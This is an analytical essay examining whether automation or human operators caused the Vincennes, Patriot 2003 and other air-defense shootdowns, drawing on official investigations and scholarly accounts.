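Bode and Watts argue that the problem is wider than poor management of Patriot, drawing on a catalog of 28 air defense systems and a closer study of four that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As militaries automated more tasks, operators went from actively controlling these systems to passively supervising them. Bode and Watts describe the operators' remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex" because they have little to do most of the time, then a few seconds to judge the output of a system they may not understand.

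Bode and Watts add that governments came to accept this arrangement without openly debating it, because each step was small. They argue that for human control to be meaningful, operators must know how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question its output. They want international law to require all of this. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not meet the requirement to know the system's weaknesses, because nobody had properly taught them about the misclassifications seen in tests.

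The evidence from outside the United States is weaker. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher seems to have operated without the command vehicle and large radar that normally support it, and it is unknown how much of the process was automatic.

In 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the crew was working manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the software did not mislead the operator. Full automation might not have saved the aircraft, though, because a Tor in automatic mode reportedly targets anything it does not recognize as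 friendly.

The Tor operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach his superiors. Both cases support the claim that air defense crews have an almost impossible job, but they are much weaker evidence that automation made it that way.

### Decisions made years before combat

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials settle the requirements first and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system in that order. Users mostly give feedback during testing, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

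One result is hard-to-use equipment. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway.

As a result, developers also misjudge how soldiers will use a system. In 1991 Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. This error let an enemy missile through, whereas in 2003 Patriot shot down friendly aircraft.

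Ding's best-documented example is Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and how fast. His managers replied that screen space was limited, that operators might have too much to read and that the radar's beam could distort the figure. The Navy had also not asked for it. Operators therefore had to work out the change themselves by comparing altitude readings from different moments, even during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy and RCA discussed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

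Ding argues that the missing indicator made an error like the Vincennes crew's more likely. He also cites a General Accounting Office report on the Navy's tests of Aegis, in which crews could roughly guess the direction, timing, and type of simulated threats. The office did its interviews before the shootdown and published the report three weeks after it, so hindsight is less of a concern than usual.

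Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the software. This argument counts against blaming the operators. It also counts against the Defense Science Board's proposal to give operators more control, unless they also get better information.

Ding's general theory is harder to establish. The waterfall model was the Pentagon's normal way of buying software, so it must also have produced many systems that never had such an accident. For contrast, Ding describes the Air Force's planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when it struggled with the number of flights, they fixed it within 12 hours. But a flight-planning tool does not have to tell friends from enemies, and people can usually correct a bad schedule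 before anyone gets hurt. Ding's account of individual decisions, such as the one about Jaffe's indicator, is more convincing than this comparison.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept almost all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and Bode and Watts call the operator's role impossible. Both claims could be reasons to remove the operator. The Army's slow progress with training after 2003 also fits Heller's argument that people are hard to improve. And if better procurement would produce better software for operators, it should also produce better software for autonomous weapons.

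Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from Donald Norman's book *The Design of Future Things* for the range between manual control and full, reliable automation. Operators under manual control stay in practice because they follow each track themselves, and nobody needs to step in when automation is fully reliable. In between, the machine does enough of the work to leave people unprepared, yet still fails in ways that only they can correct. By Hawley's own description, then, a military could solve the problem either by giving work back to people or by making the machine good enough to do without them.

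Which remedy makes sense depends on whether reliable full automation is attainable in the airspace concerned. In 2017 Hawley thought it was not and would not be for the foreseeable future. Better classifiers could overturn that judgment, but his points about boredom and lost skills would still hold. Removing the operator without a classifier that is reliable in mixed air traffic would leave the brittle software unchecked, but if such a classifier existed, his evidence would become an argument for removal.

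Scharre also stresses that a flaw in shared software can repeat itself in battery after battery, which is a reason to set the standard of proof high. After the 2003 shootdowns, people changed how Patriot operated. Scharre thinks a version nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft, because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training and one locked onto an American F-16 soon after the Tornado was lost. This is a good argument for keeping someone who can stop the system after its first error. The argument holds despite most of Hawley's doubts about human supervision, because stopping the system after an error is much easier than catching the first error within a minute.

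Hawley accepts that high automation is clearly necessary in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insisted on approving every shot, or who trusted the machine too little, could be overwhelmed. Scharre agrees, and counts at least 30 countries with defenses that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval. A return to manual control is therefore hardly possible against missiles. Operators usually have more time when the target is an aircraft, and they run more risk of hitting a friendly one.

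Patriot's rules in 2003 already roughly limited automatic fire to missiles and left aircraft to people. This did not protect the two jets, because the software had classified both engagements as missile defense, and a safeguard that depends on the classification cannot catch an error in it. Commanders would have to choose the mode on other grounds, such as intelligence that a mass attack was coming. With nine missiles in 30 days, they had little reason to leave the automatic mode on all the time in Iraq, although a crew that had switched it off would have had very little time to switch it back on.

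## Whether a machine would have held fire on the Vincennes

Of the three shootdowns, the Vincennes's seems the most likely to have been prevented by a more capable machine. In 1988 the ship's main computer had the airliner's altitude and transponder code right, but the crew reported both incorrectly to the captain. In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the software itself misclassified the jets.

The record of the shootdown is unusually detailed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense investigation. Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, used the ship's magnetic tapes to recover the airliner's path second by second and most of the operators' button presses. They could not recover what the captain and the two senior officers beside him had called up on their displays.

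### The tapes and the crew's account

Flight 655 took off at 06:47 GMT, four minutes after the ship had opened fire on the Iranian gunboats.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Height and speed on the tapes | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The identification supervisor reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
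| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The captain tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain holds fire, because nobody has detected a fighter's radar |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Late in this minute, the tactical information coordinator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
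| 06:54:05 | About 12 | About 12,400 feet, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The missiles hit; several operators later recall a height of 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The ship's report later that day put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with codes 1100 in Mode II and 6675 in Mode III. According to the tapes, it climbed until the missiles hit it, never exceeded about 385 knots and sent only code 6760 in Mode III.

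The airliner was also inside its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide at that point. Flight 655 was a little over three miles west of the center. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, had seen other airliners keep to the centerline and thought the offset was suspicious. The large screen in front of his air-warfare officer showed the corridor as a line with no width.

Much of the accurate evidence was ambiguous. Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370. The ship detected no radar from the aircraft, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off, and the Airbus's weather radar had a narrow beam that the ship would probably have missed. The steady climb was one of the few clues that pointed clearly away from an attack.

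### The false Mode II reading

An IFF interrogator can calculate how far away a transponder is by timing its reply. The identification supervisor had set a distance, called the "range gate", by hand on his console, and it did not follow the aircraft he had selected.

He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, which put the gate over the airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved toward the ship with the airliner, but the gate stayed near the runway. A reply from a military aircraft parked there would have shown up on his console as if the airliner had sent it.

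A parked aircraft more than 40 miles away would normally be below the ship's radio horizon. But that day the air over the Gulf formed a duct, a layer that traps radio waves and carries them along the surface. Analysts calculated that the duct reached up to about 485 feet and greatly extended the range of the ship's equipment. Fogarty's team never established which aircraft had replied, but suggested it may have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport.

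The crew had two chances to catch the mistake. The ship's main computer automatically interrogated air tracks in Modes II and III about once a minute and matched the replies to tracks. It never received a Mode II reply from the airliner. The tactical information coordinator also queried the aircraft again after hearing the F-14 report and got only a Mode III reply, but the track kept the F-14 tag that another operator had already given it on the large screens.

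### The check of the flight schedule

When the track first appeared, the identification supervisor checked the list of commercial flights and did not find Flight 655, although it was there. The regional command had first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June, and these listed the flight as departing at 9:50 Iranian time (06:20 GMT) on Tuesdays and Sundays. The third of July was a Sunday, but the flight left 27 minutes late. Cox cites this delay, the darkness of the room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai as reasons the check failed.

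A computer converts time zones reliably and does not need a light, but the delay could have made it miss the flight too. If it accepted only departures within, say, 15 minutes of the schedule, it would have found no match and might have treated that as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner. A program that checked which listed flight had not yet left would have found Flight 655 at once, because the next departures from Bandar Abbas were more than two hours away. Someone would have had to know how punctual Iranian airliners were and design the program accordingly.

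### Scenario fulfillment

The false Mode II reading explains why the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14, but not why the tactical information coordinator called out a falling altitude while his own console showed a rising one. Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings closed.

The medical team suggested that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. When the brief Mode II reading seemed to confirm this expectation, the coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that they were watching an F-14. The team thought that from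 then on the coordinator unconsciously altered what he passed on so that it fitted an attack.

The others did not challenge his version. He considered the officer in charge of the air-defense consoles weak and inexperienced, and in effect took over that officer's job. He used "every open spot" on the voice circuit to warn about the aircraft, and was yelling by the end. The air-warfare officer beside the captain had the aircraft's correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

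This account fits the testimony, but the medical team inferred it afterward from the gap between the tapes and what people remembered. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations, that the coordinator may have called out only distances, which were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for heights, or that he may have confused the two figures on his display. One sailor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's real height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. Three other people supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Admiral Crowe noted in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

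The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat because it was climbing, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when his ship pointed a fire-control radar at it. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Carlson was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Still, he judged it correctly with less advanced equipment, which suggests that the crew of the Vincennes needed a calm second opinion at least as much as a better machine.

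### A reused track number

In her 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway argues that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. Drawing on interviews with Captain Rogers, she argues that the crew confused two aircraft because the computer had changed a track number without alerting them.

The Vincennes first assigned the airliner track number 4474. The Sides was also tracking it and reported it over the ships' shared data link as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, all without alerting the operators. Another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, and a British ship passed that track on to the Vincennes.

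Rogers recalled asking "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Someone typed in the number and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at about 459 knots, which would have been true of the A-6.

The tapes give this story some support. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474, the A-6, for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two sailors later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it was 380. Stress alone does not readily explain why both figures were so close to the A-6's speed.

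Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes that crew members recalled. Most of the earlier ones were within 2,000 feet of the altitudes on the tapes and rose with them, while most of the later ones were much too low and fell. She took this as evidence of two aircraft, but it is weak because she sorted the recollections by how well they matched the climbing airliner, so the matching group was bound to climb. The same pattern would appear if the crew had watched one aircraft and begun to misreport its altitude near the end.

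The timing is a bigger problem for the mix-up explanation. The US Department of Defense investigation found that track 4474 dropped out of the system about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so it had apparently gone by the time the coordinator began to report a descent. The mix-up may have given people the idea of a fast, descending aircraft, but it can hardly have been the source of the altitudes they called out in the last half minute. Cox nevertheless presents this explanation as established fact.

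Dotterway's wider argument does not depend on the A-6. She found almost no negative feedback, the engineering term for anything that pushes a system back when it starts to go wrong. No friendly aircraft was near enough to look at the airliner. The air-warfare officer, who was supposed to check reports for the captain, was also busy talking to headquarters by radio. The regional commander had no live data of his own and had to rely on reports from the Vincennes. The one real correction came from an officer who jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, and the engagement went on.

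If Dotterway is right about the track number, the error came from the way people and software exchanged information, and calmer operators could have made it too. That weakens Arkin's use of the shootdown as an example of human emotion. The argument for a machine still holds for altitude, because the ship's computer kept a single storage number for the airliner from first detection until the missiles hit, and software using that number would not have looked up the wrong aircraft.

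### If the captain had relied only on the computer

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on data from the ship's main computer, the command and decision system, he "might not have engaged TN 4131". This is the closest the official record comes to a finding that the machine would have done better. The computer had recorded no Mode II reply and showed a continuous climb, so relying on it would have removed both of the crew's main errors. But Fogarty's conclusion was tentative, and he was imagining a captain who read the computer's data and then made the decision himself.

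The two senior officers who reviewed his findings disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one report had been decisive. He also denied that the false Mode II reading was a critical error. He argued that without it the track would have kept its "assumed hostile" label, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way as an F-14.

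Crowe pointed to facts that correcting the crew's mistakes would not have changed. The ship was already fighting Iranian boats. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the military used, was flying straight toward the ship and had not answered any warnings. Rogers had very little time to decide. A machine would have received the same evidence, and if Crowe was right, even a machine unaffected by stress would have fired under the same rules.

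Crowe's view warrants caution. He was defending an officer whose conduct had embarrassed the Navy, and he had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, though he later admitted it was in Iranian waters. The sequence of events also suggests that information mattered to Rogers. He announced that he intended to fire roughly two minutes before anyone told him that the aircraft was descending, so the F-14 label must have been a large part of his reason. He then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile limit he had set, because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. Since he waited for that reason, he might well have waited longer if he had known that the aircraft was climbing and had never sent a military code.

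### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the two errors differ. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the aircraft is a fighter than if it is an airliner. Multiplying the starting odds that the aircraft is a fighter by each ratio gives the final odds. The ratios below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Invented ratio (fighter : airliner) | Odds so far | Chance of a fighter |
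|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 1:1 | 50% |
| The aircraft is climbing | 1:10 | 1:10 | 9% |
| It replies in Mode III | 1:2 | 1:20 | 5% |
| It does not answer the radio | 2:1 | 1:10 | 9% |
| False Mode II reading | 50:1 | 5:1 | 83% |

A machine with only the first three pieces of evidence would calculate about a 9 percent chance that the aircraft was a fighter. Adding the false reading raises that to about 83 percent, even though the calculation is correct.

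The crew also thought the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Suppose a descent counts 10:1 toward a fighter and a climb counts 10:1 toward an airliner. With both errors, the odds of a fighter are 500:1, or 99.8 percent. Correcting the altitude error lowers the probability to 83 percent, which still favors a fighter. Calm reasoning can fix that error because the right answer was already on the screen, but it can't fix a false input it has no reason to doubt.

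A well-designed machine might have had reason to give the reading less weight. The 50:1 ratio would be correct if, for example, half of all fighters produced such a reading but only 1 percent of airliners did, through stray signals. If ducting and a misplaced gate raised the second figure to 10 percent, the ratio would fall to 5:1 and the chance that the aircraft was a fighter would fall to 33 percent. The machine could also take into account that later interrogations never repeated the reading. If that evidence had a ratio of 1:5, the chance would drop back to about 9 percent. But the designers would have had to anticipate the problem with the gate, which Fogarty's team worked out only after the shootdown.

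The other numbers are also debatable. Radio silence gets only 2:1 because an airliner had several innocent reasons not to answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency. The crew also addressed some warnings on the military frequency to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot would not have thought these were meant for him even if he had heard them. The Vincennes sent no warnings on air traffic control frequencies.

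The ratio for climbing may overstate the evidence for an airliner, since a fighter on its way to patrol also climbs. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent. They would not be if a fighter were posing as an airliner, because its pilot would climb gently, stay in the corridor and reply in Mode III to maintain the disguise. The crew could not rule this out, since Iranian military aircraft had sometimes followed commercial routes.

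Assuming even odds is another simplification. The investigators counted ten scheduled civilian flights from Bandar Abbas on 3 July, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. On an ordinary morning the odds should have favored an airliner, though a gun battle nearby made a fighter more likely than usual. If the starting odds are four airliners to one fighter, the same evidence with the false reading gives a 56 percent probability of a fighter instead of 83 percent.

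### Automating the interrogation gate

Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow whichever track the operator had selected. This would probably have prevented the false reading. By 06:50, when the supervisor reported the reading, the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than the airfield was. A gate that moved with the airliner would have excluded replies from aircraft on the ground there, unless the gate was very wide.

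The main doubt is when the code appeared. In the first moments after takeoff, the airliner and the parked aircraft were in the same direction from the ship and at nearly the same distance, so a moving gate would have covered both. The supervisor remembered seeing the code three or four minutes before the engagement, when the airliner was well out over the water. If he was right, a moving gate would have covered the airliner and excluded the parked aircraft.

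The main computer provides some evidence from the same morning. It matched replies to tracks automatically, in the same atmospheric conditions, and never linked a Mode II code to Flight 655. But it made only a handful of attempts, which could have missed a rare stray reply. A later inspection found that one of the 16 phase shifters in the ship's IFF antenna had no output. Technical staff thought the fault was minor but said it could let in occasional replies from the wrong direction, which no range gate would filter out.

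The crew might have labeled the aircraft an F-14 even without the reading. Several people in the room believed they had also heard a warning about F-14s from the ship's signals intelligence team. Fogarty thought the team had probably given one. Crist noted that the team denied it, and that the supervisor confirmed making his own identification. If there was a separate warning, part of the crew would have expected an F-14 anyway.

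An automatic gate is a very modest kind of automation. It would have corrected one instrument and left every decision, including the choice of targets, to the crew. Of all the possible changes, it is perhaps the one most likely to have saved the airliner.

### Aegis firing by its own rules

If the same software had fired on its own, the result would have depended on the doctrine the Vincennes crew had entered. The public version of the US Department of Defense report blacks out the first item on that day's doctrine list, and the legible items include no rule for launching missiles automatically. One of the ship's two close-in guns, which can shoot down incoming missiles without an operator, was broken. The other was in automatic mode, but with "hold fire" switched on.

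Under one legible rule, the computer labeled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which describes a high, fast missile. If the crew had allowed Aegis to fire only at such targets, it would not have fired at Flight 655, but it also would not have fired at a real F-14 approaching at 380 knots.

A rule broad enough to stop an F-14 would have destroyed the airliner. Suppose the crew had set Aegis to fire at any assumed enemy that came within 20 miles, kept closing and did not answer. Standing orders already labeled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Flight 655 met the other conditions at 06:52, so the computer would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did. This rule is very close to what Rogers announced at 06:51 that he intended to do. He held fire at 20 miles only because he noticed that something was missing and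 changed his mind.

The formal rules of engagement were more careful, requiring positive identification before a ship could treat an aircraft as hostile, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Software of that period could not judge intent, so programmers would have had to use measurable substitutes such as distance, heading and failure to answer warnings, all of which counted against Flight 655.

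The ship's alert rules are another reason for doubt. They were supposed to warn operators about inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew through that band, yet the investigators recorded that no target triggered an alert during the engagement, and they did not explain why. The rules may have had further conditions, but the missing alert shows how hard it can be to predict what a written rule will do with a real track.

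### Better software, with and without the captain

Software far simpler than modern AI could have advised the captain better. It could have compared successive heights, checked the airliner's position against the full width of the corridor, found the late flight on the schedule and reported that no Mode II reply belonged to this track. The ship or its computer already had all this information.

Getting it to Rogers would have been harder. His screen was set up for the fight with the gunboats, and he normally relied on operators to read the numerical displays for him. Crowe doubted that the height had been decisive, but he wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The air-warfare officer had the correct height in front of him and did not read it, and a line of text on one more console could easily have gone unread too.

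A vague warning might have failed too, just as the officer's call of "possible COMAIR" did. He offered a different opinion but no evidence against the F-14 identification. A message that the military code had come from the airfield, and that the aircraft had climbed continuously since takeoff, would have given Rogers a reason to drop the F-14 label. Carlson, on the Sides, reached the right conclusion with much less help.

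Better software that could fire on its own would not have needed to get the captain's attention. With the data on the tapes, and without the false reading, it would probably have rated the aircraft unlikely to be a fighter. Whether it then held fire would have depended on the policy people had written for it. Fogarty warned that any aircraft, including a commercial one, could be on a suicide mission, so a commander could not disregard one just because it was in an air corridor and replying in Mode III. A machine that followed this advice strictly might have shot down the Airbus even after identifying it correctly.

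Speed would have helped only a little. In the last two minutes one operator asked more than 20 times for permission to point a guidance radar at the target, while the officer who had to approve it kept pressing the wrong buttons. A machine could have avoided this delay. It could also have waited through the 17 seconds between the firing key and the launch, when the airliner flew nearly two miles. But the extra time would have shown only that the aircraft had climbed another 600 feet. Waiting much longer was risky if the aircraft was hostile, because it was already within the 13-mile range of the Maverick missiles Iran had, and the ship's own defenses became less effective inside 10 miles.

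The best argument for leaving Rogers out of the decision to fire is that his crew had the airliner's correct altitude in front of them and did not use it, whereas software would have. But if the designers had connected the software to the supervisor's console, it would also have used the Mode II reading. Unless they had programmed it to discount that reading, it would probably have fired at the airliner too.

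## What failed in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In both Patriot shootdowns, unlike on the Vincennes, the error began with the computer, which displayed a friendly jet as an enemy missile. Soldiers then acted on the display. Whether a more capable machine would have done better depends on why the display was wrong. The answer is fairly clear for the Tornado, but the published accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown contradict each other.

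The evidence is also weaker for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. British investigators had the Tornado's accident recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from Britain and the United States. The US Army has kept its full report on the F/A-18 secret. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had traveled with one of the Patriot battalion's batteries, reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. He had left by the night of the shootdown, and his account of it comes from Army sources he did not name.

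### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair flying home from a mission over Iraq. It was flying at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and the pilot had just begun his descent when the Patriot missile hit at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track, got no reply and fired.

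A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army. The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were "very broad" |
| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent a crew from firing in self-defense at a friendly aircraft that Patriot had classed as a missile |
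| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early, and had practiced on generic threats more than on Iraqi ones or false alarms |
| Autonomous battery operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1 |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
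| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures did not allow for the positions and firing arcs of the Patriot batteries |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for flying without IFF was misleading |

The board used "autonomous" to describe a battery operating apart from its headquarters, not a machine acting without people. The crew could reach the battalion only by radio, through a neighboring battery that had the proper voice and data links.

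The classification criteria matter most to whether a more capable machine would have helped. The software worked as designed, but its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a Tornado descending toward its base met them. McCarthy (2013) studied the accident in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, using a method devised by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson argues that an accident can happen without any part failing, and that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. Patriot's classifier is an example, because a more reliable version with the same criteria would still have labeled the Tornado a missile.

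The board thought the criteria for classifying a target as a missile should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tightening them would have meant narrowing the range of flight profiles that counted as a missile, which did not require artificial intelligence. It would also have increased the chance of missing a weapon nobody expected Iraq to have.

The board also thought that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the existing software might have corrected the mistake. How long the crew could have waited is uncertain. The board said they had about one minute to decide, but Hawley puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals, such as the whole time the track was on the screen and the time left after it became a threat. If the crew had less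 than 10 seconds, they could hardly have waited for the jet to turn or level off.

### The silent transponder

The Tornado's ground crew tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission.

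The board's most likely explanation was that the transponder's power supply had failed. Certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew could have flown the whole mission without knowing the transponder was dead. Procedures existed for flying without one, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the fault. According to Riggs, other Patriot soldiers first heard that the airmen who died were at fault, and press reports later claimed they had failed to turn the transponder on. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either deliberately or by accident.

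A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The effect of the missing Mode 1 codes is less certain. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, and the board concluded that the lack of codes made the accident more likely. But the codes could have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, which would have been impossible if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

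The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to identify the jet as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* adds that no Iraqi aircraft were flying at the time. Anti-radiation missiles are normally launched from aircraft, so this should have counted heavily against the label on the screen. Neither the software's criteria nor the crew's procedures seem to have taken it into account.

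### The British and American explanations

US Central Command announced its own findings on 14 May 2004, the day the British summary went to Parliament. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules, and found no negligence.

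The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered the rules part of the problem. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings, singled out the transponder failure, the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement as factors.

The two accounts can both be right about the transponder, but they suggest different remedies. Central Command's account suggests fixing the aircraft, and the British did make changes there. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The British account suggests changing Patriot as well. It seems more useful because some transponders will inevitably fail, and a weapon that treats the lack of a reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile will eventually encounter a friendly aircraft that doesn't reply.

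Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson* quotes investigators who called the transponder failure a prime cause but also warned missile operators never to become "overly reliant" on their machines. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests until 2001, put more weight on the rules of engagement, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who could not tell a missile from an airplane needed much more restrictive ones.

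### An F-16 fires back

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile system and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Fox News, citing Central Command, reported damage to the radar but no American casualties. The Defense Science Board counted this as the third fratricide incident involving Patriot, although Patriot did not fire. In this case a person made the final misidentification. The pilot knew that a radar was tracking him, but not whose it was.

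### False tracks before the second shootdown

By then, Patriot crews had been seeing two kinds of error on their screens. Sometimes the system displayed a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile. More often, according to Riggs, it displayed a missile where there was nothing, which the Army called a "spurious" track. CBS News quoted an Army report that such tracks appeared at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater".

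Riggs saw both before the invasion. At a camp in Kuwait, soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the soldiers had to learn to recognize them on their own.

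There were signs of friendly-fire problems before 2003. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in Patriot tests in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed such problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a battery with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation if the missiles had been real.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch even in automatic mode. This arrangement was still in force ten days later, when the F/A-18 was flying home.

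### The F/A-18

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying south after a bombing mission. Below them, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's advance through the Karbala Gap, where intelligence officers had predicted attacks by missiles with chemical warheads. An American E-3 radar plane was tracking the jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown, and nobody had matched its tracks to the E-3's, according to Lewis's CNA paper.

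According to Central Command's summary, as Ricks reported it, one battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the targets. With each report, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

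Riggs's sources identified the second battery as Echo, the one he had traveled with. They said the track looked unlike any false track its crew had seen. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position.

The tactical director at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted to prepare for a launch, not start one. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making the launchers ready let the computer fire, and it did so a few seconds later. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

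Ricks's article instead describes the order as a command to launch two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story reposted on NBC News Clone, quotes the summary as saying that the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were then launched. This wording is closer to Hawley's account than to Ricks's. The summary also reports that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it doesn't explain how.

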